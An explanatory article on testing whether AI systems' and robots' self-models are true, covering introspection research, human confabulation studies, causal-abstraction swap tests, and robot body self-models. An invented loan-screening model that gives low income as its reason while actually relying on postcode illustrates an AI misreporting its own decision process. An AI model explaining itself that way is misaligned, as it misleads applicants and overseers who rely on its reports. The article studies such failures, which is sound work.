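# Testing Whether an AI System's Self-Model Is True of the System

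## What a self-model is and what it means for one to be faithful

A self-model is a description of a system that the system carries or produces. A factory robot holds a geometric model of its own arm and uses it to work out where its gripper is. Some image classifiers output a short list of the features that led to each decision. A chatbot that recommends one flat over another will give a fluent explanation if a user asks why. People or machines rely on these descriptions, and each may be wrong about the system it describes. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and psychology have devised ways to test whether such descriptions are accurate, though they use different terms.

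### Networks, activations and probes

Many of these systems are neural networks. A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded text, and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list, such as scores for possible labels or next words. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the numbers the layers compute, called activations, depend on the input.

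A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is a network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's customer-service conversations.

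Because a network's weights come from training, engineers can read every number in it and still not know what rule it follows. They can learn a little about the rule with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. For example, a researcher might record the activations while the network processes a thousand sentences in the past tense and a thousand in the present, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense. The probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information.

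### Where self-models come from and what they describe

Engineers build some self-models deliberately. One example is a robot's kinematic model, the equations that give the position of its hand from the angles of its joints. Another is an explanation layer, a part of a network that every decision must pass through and whose outputs have names people can read. The simplest example is a paragraph that the developer writes and places before every conversation to tell a chatbot its name and its maker.

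Other self-models arise in training. A robot can learn the shape of its body by moving and watching the result, and a language model can pick up some ability to state its own preferences without being trained to. A self-model's origin affects how it is likely to fail. A kinematic model that was right when installed becomes wrong if somebody bends the arm, whereas a learned self-model may never have been right. Many self-models have both origins, with engineers designing the structure and training filling in the content.

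Self-models also differ in subject, and the subject decides what evidence counts against them.

| What the self-model describes | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Body | "The forearm is 30 cm long" | A ruler |
| Internal mechanism | "The beak led to the label 'parrot'" | The label stays when an experimenter removes the beak's influence inside the network |
| Behavioural tendencies | "I choose the cheaper option" | A record of choices that favours the dearer one |
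| Identity | "I am version 2 of this model" | The developer's release records |

The last two rows come mostly from language models, which make statements about themselves when asked. These statements, called self-reports, are one expression of a self-model. A poor self-report does not prove that the system has no better information internally.

### Faithful, plausible, grounded

A self-model is faithful if it is true of how the system computes or behaves, at the level of detail the self-model gives. A description can be faithful to a system's behaviour but not to its mechanism. For example, one program might double a number by multiplying it by two, and another by adding it to itself. "It multiplies by two" is faithful to the behaviour of both programs, but only to the mechanism of the first.

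A self-model is plausible if it convinces a reader, and grounded if it results from the state or process it describes. A self-model that is true only by luck or from general knowledge is not grounded.

An invented case shows how these can differ. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and its engineers have shown by experiment that the model's decisions depend on the applicant's postcode and hardly at all on income.

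- The model rejects an application and gives low income as the reason. Any loan officer would believe it. The explanation is plausible and false.
- The model answers instead that it gives great weight to postcodes. This is true, but the model learned the sentence from a product leaflet among its training texts. Had the engineers retrained the model to ignore postcodes, it would have produced the same sentence. The report is true and ungrounded.
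- The model has never seen a leaflet. It reports a heavy reliance on postcodes, and when the engineers weaken that reliance, without telling the model, the report weakens to match. Now the report is true and grounded.

A report can also be grounded but inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that responds to every change in weight but always reads two kilos too high.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives a real counterpart of the leaflet in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model might correctly call itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design for such networks) because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore asks for accuracy and grounding separately and adds two further conditions. First, the internal state must not influence the report through text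 the model has already written, since any reader could see the model's odd answers and conclude that something is wrong with it. Second, the model must register the state internally as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the second condition.

Papers define "faithful" and "grounded" differently, so readers need to check the definitions in each one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for a match with behaviour. It infers a model's preferences from its choices, asks the model to state those preferences as numbers, and computes the correlation between the two sets. A report could match behaviour by luck, so the paper treats grounding as a separate, causal property and reserves "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. Research on explanation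 methods often uses "faithful" for a match with the internal computation, which is a stricter requirement. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) calls an explanation grounded when the causal mechanism it states matches observable changes in measurements. This is close to what Atkinson and colleagues mean by "faithful", and it doesn't depend on what caused the explanation.

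### What fluent explanations are worth in people

Half a century of psychological research on people suggests that a confident, detailed account is weak evidence that the speaker knows, although the findings are less negative than popular accounts of them.

The classic text is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review that includes a series of small experiments. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually all denied it.

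In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third said the words had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the actual influence poorly. For some targets nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than the cue could have influenced.

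Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people consult a theory of what usually causes what, and report whatever cause seems likely. Because such theories are often right, people's reports are often right too. Nisbett and Wilson call these reports "incidentally correct", which makes them true and ungrounded in the sense above. They support this explanation with a 1931 experiment by Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most solved the problem only after Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, and slightly under a third later credited that hint. Maier showed some subjects a useless cue first, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped. Without this second result, the subjects who correctly credited the hint would have seemed to be good introspectors.

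One objection is that Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, as they openly say. (They add that their own predictions about which stimuli would matter were no better than their subjects' reports.) Another comes from a philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which argues that the stocking case tests whether people know the causes of their decision process, when introspection was only ever supposed to reveal the process itself. That objection seems to fairly limit what the case proves about introspection in general, but it doesn't make the shoppers' answers correct, since the interviewer had asked them why they chose as they did.

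Another weakness of the early experiments was that they showed an influence across a group but could not establish that position had decided any one shopper's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get around this. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught only 13% of the 354 swaps on the spot, and no more than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards. Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the reasons for swapped faces as confident, specific and emotional as those for real choices. Some reasons cited features that only the rejected face had, so they were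 clearly confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation constructed without access to the real cause. Others were too general to assign to either face, and a few still described the face the person had originally picked. The team named the effect choice blindness, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had never received.

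Researchers now disagree about how blind people are to changes in their own choices. Detection depends heavily on the study's design. Participants detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* and 60.9% of 238 altered identification decisions in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, where they reported more than half of the detections only in retrospect. Such late reports might mean that people notice the change but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise, in 64 participants across two computerised versions of the task. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap. Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after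 the original study ruled out a fear of speaking up.

The pupil data weaken the claim that people do not know what they chose, though pupils can react to something a person has not consciously noticed. The dispute matters less for judging explanations than it might seem. A participant who noticed the swap and defended the wrong face anyway was being polite or indifferent rather than confabulating, but the listener still heard a confident, detailed reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

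People can do much better than this. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine listed attributes for each option, and then said how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to recover the weights participants had used. Stated and recovered weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for getting the weights right, did clearly worse, so general theories of what matters in a home cannot account for all of the participants' accuracy.

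These conditions made accurate introspection easier, because the attributes were in plain view and participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose. Nobody would list a stocking's position on a table as an attribute. Together, the studies suggest that people report well on considerations they deliberately weigh and badly on influences that never struck them as reasons. Both kinds of report sound alike. Morris and colleagues could tell accurate participants from inaccurate ones only by fitting models to their choices, since questionnaires about how introspective participants thought they were did not predict accuracy.

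### Useful because simplified

A description of a system may be better for leaving out nearly everything about it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has built a theory of the brain on this idea. In the theory, the brain attends to some signals by giving them more influence than others on what it does next. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the attention schema as a simplified model of this process, which the brain uses to monitor, predict and help control its own attention. Because attention strongly shapes behaviour, a system that can predict its own attention can better predict what it will do. The same model may help it predict other agents, whose attention works in a similar way. Several groups have given artificial networks an attention schema and improved their performance on some tasks.

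A simplified model is more useful than a complete copy of the machinery of attention, which would take as much computation to run as the machinery itself and would produce its predictions too late.

A simplified self-model is still true if what it says holds at the level of detail it gives. A schema that represents attention as resting on the face to the left, and omits the millions of neurons whose competition produced that outcome, is incomplete but true. It is false if the brain is in fact amplifying signals from the face on the right. Similarly, a kinematic model that treats a slightly flexible arm as rigid is a simplification if it is specified as accurate to within a centimetre and the arm bends by a millimetre. If the specified accuracy is a tenth of a millimetre, the same equations are in error. Some omissions are harder to classify. "The decision took income and postcode into account"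 leaves out the proportions, and if postcode accounted for 95% of the decision, most readers will form a false belief even though the sentence is true. A tester has to decide what such a sentence should be taken to claim before looking at the results.

A self-model's usefulness doesn't show whether it is accurate. A robot whose self-model makes its arm two centimetres too wide will bump into fewer things, even though the model is wrong about the arm. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly accurate but useless to a loan applicant. Chacón Sartori found a similar gap when language models had to tune software and explain their choices. In compiler optimisation, where the causes of success were hard to observe, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. In tuning the training settings of machine-learning models, where the causes were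 easier to observe, the explanations succeeded more often, by 30 points. These were explanations of the software rather than of the models themselves, and the results come from only two domains and have a wide margin of uncertainty, but they show that good performance is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it. Similarly, if a network performs better with an attention schema, the schema is useful, but we can only learn how accurate it is by comparing the attention it predicts with the attention the network goes on to apply.

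## Turning a self-description into a claim that can fail

A tester can check a self-description against a system only if the description rules something out, and many self-descriptions rule out very little. Suppose the hypothetical loan-screening model above generates this explanation for an applicant: "I looked at whether you could afford the repayments." That fits a model that divides the monthly repayment by the applicant's income, but it also fits one that uses their postcode, because people in richer postcodes can more often afford their repayments.

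Suppose a model that screens loan applications says it decides by whether the applicant can afford the repayments. To make this statement testable, the tester has to settle which variable it refers to, how specific the claim is, which inputs it covers and what result would refute it. "Afford" might refer to income alone or to the repayment as a share of income. If the tester chooses the share, the claim might be that it has some effect on decisions, or that it has a larger effect than anything else on the form. Both are claims about behaviour. The claim might also be that the model works out the share internally and decides from the result, which is a claim about mechanism. One testable version, limited to a range of inputs, would be: "For salaried applicants asking for less than £20,000, the repayment's share of income affects my decisions more than any other item on the form." The tester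 then takes a few hundred real forms and replaces one item at a time with the same item from another applicant's form. If replacing the postcode changes more decisions than replacing the share, the claim is false.

The tester wrote this sharper version, so a test may fail because of the rewriting. Asking the model to write the sharper version itself reduces that risk. Atkinson and colleagues did this by asking models to state their preferences as numbers.

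### Why correct predictions do not establish a mechanism

If a claim is only about behaviour, it is enough to test predictions of the system's outputs on new inputs. A claim about mechanism needs further testing, because outputs cannot distinguish between systems like the two doubling programs above. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both.

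Two circuits can solve this task. The first checks whether the left and right pairs each match, then compares the results. The second computes the answer from all four shapes in one step. It also checks whether the left pair matches but never uses that result. The two circuits give the same answer on every possible input, so if the second one came with the description "I check each pair and compare the results", no list of inputs and outputs could expose the mistake. An experimenter could expose it by overwriting the result for the left pair inside each circuit, which would change the first circuit's answer but not the second's.

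*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish agreed explanations of ten simulated systems from deliberately broken ones. Measures that compared outputs, sensitivity to inputs, or the information a probe can read could not do this reliably. The only reliable measures intervened inside the system and also tested the parts that the explanation had left out.

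### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction, a formal version of this kind of test, treats the description as a small program with named variables. If changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network, the program is a causal abstraction of the network and so is faithful to its mechanism.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use a particular kind of change, the interchange intervention. A tester carries it out as follows:

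1. Write the description as a program with at least one intermediate variable, such as "the left pair matches".
2. Choose the activations that supposedly hold this variable. The pairing of variables with activations is the alignment.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Run the network on the source and record the chosen activations.
5. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.
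6. Make the same swap in the program and compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the program give the same output. With *n* possible inputs, there are *n*² ordered pairs of base and source for each variable, so researchers usually test a random sample. If the outputs match on every possible swap, Geiger, Wu and colleagues count the program as a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

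They illustrate the measure with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden units compute:

- unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network adds the units, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. When both inputs are true, the result is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05. The other three combinations of inputs give −0.5, −0.45 and −1, so the network is right on all four.

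The description under test is that unit 1 holds the first input, unit 2 holds the second, and the output is "true" if both are. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of source and base. When the tester swaps unit 1, the description predicts "true" for only four of these pairs:

| Source (sets unit 1) | Base (sets unit 2) | Network's result | Network's output | Description's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
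| true, true | true, true | 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05 | true | true |
| true, true | false, true | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 | false | true |
| true, false | true, true | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 | false | true |
| true, false | false, true | 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 | false | true |

On the other 12 pairs both outputs are "false", so three of the 16 swaps disagree. Swapping unit 2 produces three more disagreements from the same sums. Six of the 32 swaps therefore disagree, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%, as the paper reports. Four of the six land exactly on the threshold, so the accuracy would be 93.75% if a result of zero counted as "true".

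The description leaves out that each unit also picks up a little of the other input. The network needs this extra amount to reach its threshold of 1, because the two main connections contribute only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network for a single step on one of the failed swaps. This strengthened the main connections and lowered the threshold slightly, after which all 32 swaps agreed. The outputs on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

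This test puts the units at 0.45 and 0.5 together, which no input ever does. It uses such unnatural states because mechanisms that agree on every input can differ only in how they respond to interference, so a test without them would miss many false descriptions. But a description may then fail over states that don't matter to its user. Someone who only wants to predict this network's answers can ignore all six failures.

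Méloux and colleagues point out that a description with perfect interchange intervention accuracy can still be wrong about an intermediate step, because the metric checks only the final output. The metric also doesn't test activations outside the alignment.

### The objection from flexible alignments

In the two-unit network, the alignment was obvious, but larger networks tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons and to use the same neurons for several pieces. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers found no set of neurons that held "this pair matches". They found the variable by rotating the space of activations, which means describing the activations along new axes, each a weighted mix of neurons. To find these axes, they used distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that as many swaps as possible agree with the description. An alignment fitted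 this way can succeed for the wrong reasons.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the alignment may be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the result holds because a layer that keeps all inputs distinct contains everything needed to work out the required answer, and an unrestricted alignment can compute that answer itself.

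The second pairs circuit shows how this happens. It never checks whether the right pair matches, but that can be inferred from its two results, "the left pair matches" and the final answer. An alignment that combines these results treats the combination as the missing check, which makes the circuit look like the first one. To set "the left pair matches" under this alignment, however, an experimenter has to replace the rule that computes the final answer, whereas overwriting one value was enough before. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is located.

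Sutter, Minder and colleagues also fitted flexible alignments to untrained networks, which have random weights and cannot do the task. On the pairs task, an alignment to such a network reached more than 80% accuracy. The team then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Anna and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave the book to", which should continue with "Anna". The description had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Alignments to untrained models of every size reached accuracy at or near 100%.

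Results in the same paper partly answer this objection. In the main experiment, the sentences used to test the alignment were new but the names were not. When the names were new too, the flexible alignment for an untrained model failed, while the one for the trained model still scored perfectly. The alignment for the untrained model had apparently memorised names. Another result also suggests memorisation. For one description of the pairs task, the flexible alignment reached no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million examples, but more than 99% when the set was cut to 1,000.

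Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They connect it to an old worry, raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that if "implementing" a computation is defined loosely enough, it becomes trivial to claim that a system implements one. They keep a loose definition but argue that a true claim of implementation need not explain anything. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs and after further learning. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing two matches, the child should also be able to solve it when the shapes are arrows. This seems a reasonable demand of self-models, since people mostly consult them to find out what a system will do next.

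Another defence is to allow only linear alignments, such as rotations, which mix activations but cannot do much computation themselves. For the language models, the accuracy of linear alignments roughly followed the models' real skill during training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest this restriction when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

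*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that linear alignments can also mislead. It tested a rule that English does not have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one ("the woman are"). An alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation made a Pythia model appear to follow this rule. The alignment had joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates "man" from "woman" and one that pushes the verb towards the plural. Swapping the gender then changed the verb, although the model does not normally connect the two.

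Their other case is more worrying, because researchers had proposed the description in earnest. Adding 27 and 64 on paper involves carrying a one, and the researchers behind an existing benchmark suggested that language models might also compute a "carry" variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the team found a two-dimensional part of the activations that passed the swap test for this variable. Removing that part lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the part to add, even though the part can steer the answer. It isn't proof, because, as the team concedes, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

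A tester who must fit an alignment should therefore decide in advance which kinds of alignment to allow and hold back whole categories of input for the final test. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score the alignment can produce by itself, and removing the part the search finds shows whether the network needs that part. The problem is smaller for a network with a built-in explanation layer, because its engineers have already decided which activations go with which name.

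### How many swaps, and which ones

The accuracies above are averages over samples. Researchers often watch such an average as it builds up and stop when it looks convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) uses a standard bound for testers who fix the number of swaps beforehand. Estimating the accuracy to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) swaps, or 738 for a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of error. For testers who want to keep looking, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals built so that, with 95% probability, the intervals at every sample size all contain the true value. The simplest kind divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible stopping points, in shares that shrink fast enough to add up to 5%.

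The method also requires the tester to state which inputs and which swaps the average covers. In Asiaee's experiments, compressed versions of a network that reads handwritten digits served as descriptions of the full network. When the test swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, the best version agreed with the full network 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90%. When the probability was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and none of the twelve versions could be certified at 90%. A report of "90% faithful" is therefore incomplete without a description of the swaps. As Asiaee acknowledges, the statistics also don't show that a description is the right one. An alignment that joins unrelated directions could be certified too.

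An average score can also hide where a description fails. A description of the loan model that scores 90% might be slightly unreliable for everyone, or it might be perfect for salaried applicants and useless for the self-employed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore proposes searching for groups of inputs on which the description is fully faithful. If salaried applicants are such a group, the tester can narrow the claim to them and test it again on new application forms.

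### What each kind of claim can be checked against

Swaps inside a network are suited to testing claims about mechanism. But a claim that an explanation draws on the same internal cause as the answer also needs separate controls. The table below extends the earlier one to preferences and momentary states.

| Type of claim | A version that can fail | Truth to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Body | "With my arm straight, my gripper is 80 cm from my base" | An outside measurement of the robot |
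| Mechanism | "I work out the repayment's share of income and decide from that" | The effects of swapping and removing the activations that supposedly hold the share |
| Preference | "When I choose a flat, rent counts twice as much as floor area" | Weights fitted to recorded choices, or weights that the experimenters trained in |
| Momentary state | "Something is making me think of the sea right now" | The experimenter's record of what they added to the activations, including trials where they added nothing |
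| Disposition | "I refuse fewer than one in ten requests for medical advice" | A count over a stated set of requests |
| Identity | "My training data end in June 2025" | The developer's records |

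## Checking a robot's model of its own body

Claims about a body are easier to check than claims about preferences or mechanisms, because a tester can measure the body from outside. The tester sets the joints to some angles, measures where the parts of the robot end up, and compares the results with the model's predictions. The tester does not need to find out where the robot's software stores the model.

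The harder part is deciding which poses to measure. Suppose an arm moves flat on a table and has an upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 20 cm. When the elbow is straight, the gripper is 50 cm from the shoulder. A wrong model with two 25 cm links predicts the same position, whichever way the shoulder points. When the elbow is at a right angle, the wrong model's prediction is off by 7 cm. A single measurement with the elbow bent can therefore reveal an error that no number of measurements with it straight would detect.

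### Choosing movements on which candidate models disagree

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a four-legged robot that looks for such informative movements by itself. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its self-model was a small physics simulation of a body with eight limbs, and at the start its software had no information about how the limbs fitted together. The procedure ran as follows:

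1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate models that tilt in roughly the same way when they make the same movement in simulation.
3. The program looks for a new movement on which the candidates disagree as much as possible about the resulting tilt.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit all the recordings so far.
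5. After 16 movements, the program keeps the candidate with the smallest prediction error. It then searches in simulation for a gait that moves this model forwards, and the robot walks with that gait.

If the sensor readings later stop matching the model, the loop starts again. To test this, the team removed the lower part of one leg. The program then kept the arrangement of limbs it had inferred and could change only their sizes.

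The team compared the procedure with two others that used random movements. One made all 16 movements first and built the model afterwards, while the other alternated between moving and modelling. All three used about the same amount of computing, and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements, alternating with modelling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
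|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

A gap of 13 to 8 in 30 runs could well be chance, but the differences in average error are too large to be chance. Choosing movements by disagreement clearly helps, but it is still far from reliable. More than half of the runs got the arrangement of limbs wrong, and the 2.2 cm error is more than a fifth of the damaged leg's 9.7 cm length.

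A robot cannot compute any of the figures in this table, because it does not know the true form of its body, but it can compute how much its candidate models disagree. Across the 30 runs, disagreement was moderately correlated with true error (rank correlation 0.425, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Bongard and colleagues took their walking model from the run whose candidates agreed most. Because they chose from 30 runs of 16 movements each, the walking results required 480 movements rather than the 16 in that run alone.

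With the chosen model, the program produced 30 gaits in simulation, and the team ran all of them on the real robot. The robot consistently moved forwards, which it did not do with 30 random gaits, but the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. The team attributed the differences mainly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. After the damage, a new model produced a different gait that kept the robot moving forwards.

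Another reason the team used an explicit simulation was that people could check its accuracy by looking at it. They noted that a neural network would have been harder to check. Most later work uses neural networks, so testers have had to find other ways to compare the model with the body.

### Body models learned from movement and video

In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson trained a network on about 1,000 random trajectories, each of 100 points, from a robot arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an announcement from their university, reports that the network agreed with the physical arm to within about four centimetres after less than 35 hours of training. Models of this kind typically predict one thing, such as the position of the gripper, so they are little help in predicting whether the elbow will hit a shelf.

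In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to model a robot's whole body. The network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and predicts whether the point would lie on the robot's surface at those angles. By querying many points, a program can draw the entire robot in a pose it has never taken, or check whether any part of it would touch an obstacle.

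The training data came from five depth cameras, which record how far away things are, placed around an arm that moved at random. The team collected 7,888 poses from the physical arm and 10,000 from a simulated one, and kept 5% of each set for the final test. For each test pose, they measured how far points on the predicted surface lay from the scanned surface, and vice versa. They also scored two simpler methods on the same poses. One picked a random training scan, and the other picked the training scan whose joint angles were closest to those of the test pose. The network beat both. Beating the second is better evidence, because a network that had only memorised its training poses would do no better than looking up the nearest one.

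Chen and colleagues report that the model is accurate to about 1% of the workspace. For the physical arm, however, the reference shape came from scans by the same five cameras, which the team describes as very noisy. The figure for that arm therefore measures how closely the model matches those scans, which may differ from the arm's actual shape.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras, which are a lot of equipment for a robot outside a laboratory. Their network predicts which points in space the arm occupies and which of those the camera can see. A program turns these predictions into a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the one in the video. They used 10,000 video frames for training and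 tuning and 2,000 others for testing. The network's predictions were again better than both a random frame and the nearest frame.

A silhouette doesn't show depth, so an arm leaning towards the camera can look much like one leaning away. The network can tell them apart because turning the arm at its base shows the camera its other sides. To use these views, the engineers wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the program, so the robot learns only the rest of its geometry. They also scored the model on silhouettes because they lacked equipment to measure the arm in three dimensions, which they list as a limitation. The model could therefore have a low error on this test and still be wrong about depth.

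### Measuring the intact body, then damaging it

A test of a body model can start with the intact robot. The tester sets aside some poses before training, then measures the model's error on them in centimetres. The tester should report the average error, the largest error and a separate figure for each part of the body, because the average over the whole surface can be low even when the gripper's predicted position is far off.

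Task success needs to be measured separately from average error. Chen and colleagues gave a simulated arm 100 tasks that required touching a ball without hitting a block. The planning program used the self-model to find 95 routes that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. The other three led to collisions that the model had failed to predict, which matter more to somebody standing next to the robot than the average error does.

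Next, the tester damages the robot on purpose. This is a ground-truth intervention, a change whose right description the experimenter knows in advance. It allows three separate measurements:

- **Detection:** does the robot register that something has changed?
- **Localisation:** does it identify what has changed, and where?
- **Relearning:** how much new data does it need before its model fits the altered body?

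Chen and colleagues report detecting a change in a robot arm, locating it and relearning the model. In one trial they unplugged a motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and in another they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. To detect the change, their program compared the model's current error with its error on the intact arm in the same pose, and found a clear gap. To locate it, the program searched for the joint angles at which the model best reproduced the body recorded by the cameras. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90° whatever the command was. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program classified the problem as a change in the arm's shape. Relearning took 50 new examples and about eight minutes.

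The localisation result is narrower than it sounds because the program could return only two diagnoses, a broken motor or a changed shape. It would have returned one of these for any other fault. The team also never made both changes at once.

Hu and colleagues concentrated on relearning. They swapped one link of the arm for a bent copy, retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images taken after the swap, and plotted how the mismatch fell in each case. The amount of data matters because a robot with a damaged arm may not be able to make 10,000 movements safely.

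A tester should also include sham trials, which are like the others except that the robot's body stays the same. For example, a technician could take a link off the arm and put the same one back. If the robot then reports damage, its successful detections in other trials are weaker evidence that its self-model is accurate.

Prediction errors can reveal a bent link. Suppose that over 200 ordinary movements, the invented arm's gripper ended up 0.3 cm from its predicted position on average, and never more than 0.6 cm. The engineers therefore set an alarm at 1 cm. The arm then hits a heavy box, and its forearm bends by 10° at the midpoint. A bend moves the gripper by 2 × *d* × sin(half the angle of the bend), where *d* is the straight-line distance from the bend to the gripper, in this case 10 cm. The gripper misses its predicted position by 2 × 10 × sin 5° = 1.7 cm, which sets off the alarm.

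One such error shows that something is wrong, but not what. To find out, the engineers can repeat the measurement with the elbow at different angles. The table gives the error for the bent forearm and for two other possible faults, excluding the ordinary error of 0.3 cm.

| Elbow turned by | Forearm bent by 10° at its midpoint | Upper arm bent by 10° at its midpoint | Elbow sensor wrong by 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
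| 0° (straight) | 1.7 cm | 6.1 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 90° | 1.7 cm | 4.4 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 120° | 1.7 cm | 3.1 cm | 1.7 cm |

If the upper arm had bent, the error would shrink as the elbow folded and brought the gripper closer to the bend. The engineers find the same error in every pose, so they can rule out a bent upper arm.

### How a wrong model can pass

The last column of the table shows that a faulty elbow sensor produces almost the same error as a bent forearm. The two errors also point in nearly the same direction, so the resulting gripper positions are less than a millimetre apart. If the sensor is at fault and the robot relearns its body from gripper positions, its model will have a bent forearm even though the real one is straight. The model's predictions will be excellent until somebody replaces the sensor, and then they will be off by 1.7 cm.

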